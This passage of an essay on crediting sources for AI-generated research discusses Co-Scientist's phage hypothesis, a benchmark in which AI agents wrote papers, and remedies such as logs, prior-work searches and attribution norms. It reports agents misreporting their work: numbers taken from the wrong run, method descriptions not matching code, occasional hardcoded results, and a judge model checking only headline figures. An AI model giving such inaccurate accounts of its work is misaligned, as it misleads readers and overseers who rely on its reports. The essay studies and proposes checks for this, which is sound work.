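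The researchers describe their own reasoning in a similar way. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025) says that an earlier study had found cf-PICIs in multiple host species. The researchers then hypothesized that the capsids might join the tails of phages other than the usual helper. Co-Scientist seems to have taken the same step from much the same starting point.

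The result was still impressive, because the system ranked the right hypothesis first and could not have copied the finding from a published paper. It may have had an advantage because it did not share the team's assumption about where the tails came from, but it is useful for a research assistant to question an expert's assumption. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) also report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the other four hypotheses in the top five opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

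The result is weaker evidence that Co-Scientist could have solved the problem without the team's earlier work. Comparing its two days with the researchers' decade is also misleading. The team first described cf-PICIs in 2023, so some of that decade's work was in the system's input. The researchers also spent part of their time running experiments, which Co-Scientist did not do.

The team had done the experiments before posing the question to the AI, but some coverage made this order less clear. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) describes a hypothesis that "has since been demonstrated experimentally", which suggests that the AI proposed the idea first and the laboratory then confirmed it.

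The researchers could measure how much the 2023 paper contributed by running Co-Scientist again without it. Because the system can search the web, they would also have to block the paper and any articles that summarize it. If the same hypothesis still ranked first in most runs, the case for calling it independent would be much stronger. If the hypothesis no longer appeared, the result would look more like a good inference from a paper that already contained most of the answer.

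### Numbers from the wrong experiment

When an AI agent runs its own experiments, tracing its claims should be easier, because the sources are files on the same computer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied agents that had to write papers following up on recent work in the computational and physical sciences. In the benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each attempted 15 problems. GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 submissions, and only 21 passed its integrity checks.

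Most failures were mismatches between a paper and the work it described. The description of the method didn't match the code in 52 percent of the relevant checks, and numbers couldn't be traced to recorded results in 38 percent. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Papers failed checks for more obvious cheating, such as writing the desired result directly into the code, only about 1 percent of the time.

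The researchers looked up 256 numbers in the agents' files and estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. They set aside 45 of the 256 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable to the right result, 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 didn't appear at all. The 47 make up 89 percent of the 53 unsupported numbers, but the estimate is lower because it adjusts for how the researchers chose the sample. The adjusted figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all the numbers lacked support.

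| What the agent's paper reported | What the number was in its files |
| --- | --- |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of a baseline method |
| A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | The time one step took, in seconds |
| An encoder result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

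A program that only looks for the number will miss errors like these, so the researchers wrote one that also compares the words around it. Let C be the set of words near the number in the paper, and E the set of words that label a matching number in the files. The score is

number of words in both C and E ÷ √(number of words in either × number of words in C).

For example, if C has six words, E has four, and they share three, together they have seven different words. The score is 3 ÷ √(7 × 6), or about 0.46. The program certifies a number only if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than ten slightly different numbers, which would usually be wrong. The comparison guards against coincidental matches.

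In one paper, the program certified an entropy of 0.8749 because it matched a file entry labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38. The program rejected the value 0.1000 in the table, even though it occurred 24 times in the files, because the best match scored 0.11.

The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were right. But 57 to 72 percent of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable, depending on the sample, so a missing certification is a reason to check the number, not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human checkers, recognized far more of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. Among the numbers that the researchers hadn't used to tune any of the methods, the program and Claude both accepted 52, of which 51 were right.

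The program also ran on 99 of the submissions. It certified an average of 76 percent of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63 percent from another OpenAI agent, but only 8 to 17 percent from the other seven agents. These are minimum figures, so more of the numbers may be traceable. The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity highly, but the program certified only 14 percent of its numbers. The researchers suspect that the judge checked a few headline results, which were right, and didn't examine the rest.

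The pass rate also depends on which model judges the submissions. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents highest, so that ranking doesn't seem to come from OpenAI's model favoring its own company's agents. The pass rates are much less certain than the ranking. The study also covers only one benchmark, and the two people who labeled the numbers were on the research team, though they agreed on 94 percent of the 48 numbers they both checked.

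A misattributed number is like a citation to the wrong paper. The number is real, just as Brown's review is, but it doesn't come from the source the text states or implies. An auditor can find the mistake by checking the agents' files, which contain the right answer, but no such file exists for an idea from a model's training.

### Records of what a system read and did

The simplest remedy is to keep a log of every document a system receives or retrieves. For the phage test, the log would include the full prompt, the attached papers, the web pages that Co-Scientist opened, and all its hypotheses, including the low-ranked ones. Anyone could then see that the 2023 paper was part of the input. The software that runs the system should keep the log, because models often give inaccurate accounts of what influenced them.

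Such a log would establish what the system could have used during the task, but not what it relied on.

More detailed records can also connect individual claims to evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents give their results descriptive labels and insert numbers into papers from the result files instead of retyping them. They think this would prevent most of the misattribution they found. It would show that the paper reports the result it claims to report, but not that the experiment was sound.

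For published sources, Gottweis and colleagues want future agents to trace each claim to a specific figure or piece of data, because Co-Scientist can pass on errors from unreliable papers. A reader who knows which figure a claim depends on can check whether anyone has repeated the experiment. This would make it easier to check a claim's support, but the paper containing the figure might have got the idea elsewhere.

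### Searches and scores for prior work

A search for prior work can establish that someone else published the idea first, even if no log mentions them. Co-Scientist already does something like this. When it proposed the compound KIRA6 as a treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia, its review noted that researchers had explored the same target in that disease, but not with KIRA6, and rated the novelty as moderate. Such a review is more useful than calling an idea new or old, because readers can see which part is new and whose work the rest builds on.

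But Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature, as Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge, so it can miss important work behind paywalls. Smith's article could easily be among the papers it can't read. A second search, by someone who has access to a library and didn't produce the idea, would cover more and might avoid repeating the first search's mistakes. The searchers should publish their queries and databases so that, if they find nothing, readers can tell how thorough the search was.

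Models can help with this search. One author told De Bie that AI had found a connection they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. If people can overlook links within their own work, they will also overlook links to other people's.

Another option is to have referees score attribution separately, as First Proof now does. This encourages developers to improve citations and can reveal missing credit in work that is otherwise correct. A separate score would have filled a gap in the evaluation of Co-Scientist, in which experts rated its ideas on 11 research goals for novelty (3.64 out of 5 on average) and impact (3.09) but not for whether they credited their sources. The novelty ratings depended on what the experts knew, so an idea from an obscure paper could get a high score. An attribution score would have the same weakness unless the referees also searched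 for earlier sources.

### Opening the training data

Publishing the training data would let people check whether a document was available to the model. In tests of discovery, this would help show whether a system had worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data. The Imperial team instead used an unpublished result, which works even when the training data are secret. But the earlier papers that led to that result could still be in the training data.

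Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) lists further difficulties with crediting training data. A list of millions of websites might be useful to other developers, but most users could make little sense of it. Developers may also know only the web address a file came from, not who created it. A single web page can contain an article by one person, comments by another and images from a third.

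In his brief, Derek Slater points out that attribution is easier when a system fetches a page while answering, because it can link to it. Even then, part of the answer may come from the model's training. It would be reasonable to require links to fetched pages now, without waiting for a method that can trace the rest.

### Agreeing on what to credit

Technical tools can't determine which ideas need credit. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* gives "grass is green" as an example of a statement that needs no source. A newsworthy claim clearly needs one, and many cases fall in between. The framework proposes that the people affected negotiate the rules separately for each use, such as fact-checking or help with creative writing. Developers would then build the agreed system and test whether it achieves what those people wanted.

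The framework involves five groups: creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and readers. They have different interests and need different kinds of attribution. If writers mainly want to be paid, AI companies could license whole collections without tracing any particular sentence. If they want recognition for their expertise, paying their publisher doesn't provide it. Scholars usually want recognition, so an arrangement that satisfies news organizations or novelists could still leave Smith without credit.

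Negotiation also favors whoever has more power. The framework cites the programming site Stack Overflow, which announced a deal to license its users' answers and then banned users who began deleting their contributions in protest. Scholars may not do much better against large publishers and AI companies.

Slater expects much of attribution to depend on policy and social norms, as academic citation already does, and warns that impractical requirements could discourage legitimate reuse. A workable academic norm might require a record of the input, a documented search and a citation to the earliest source found, but not a list of everything in the training data.

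Someone would also have to represent authors like Smith when these rules are negotiated. She published one obscure article in 1975 and may have retired or died, and her publisher may care more about licensing income than about crediting her. Scholarly societies and libraries would be better advocates, since they want old work to remain findable.
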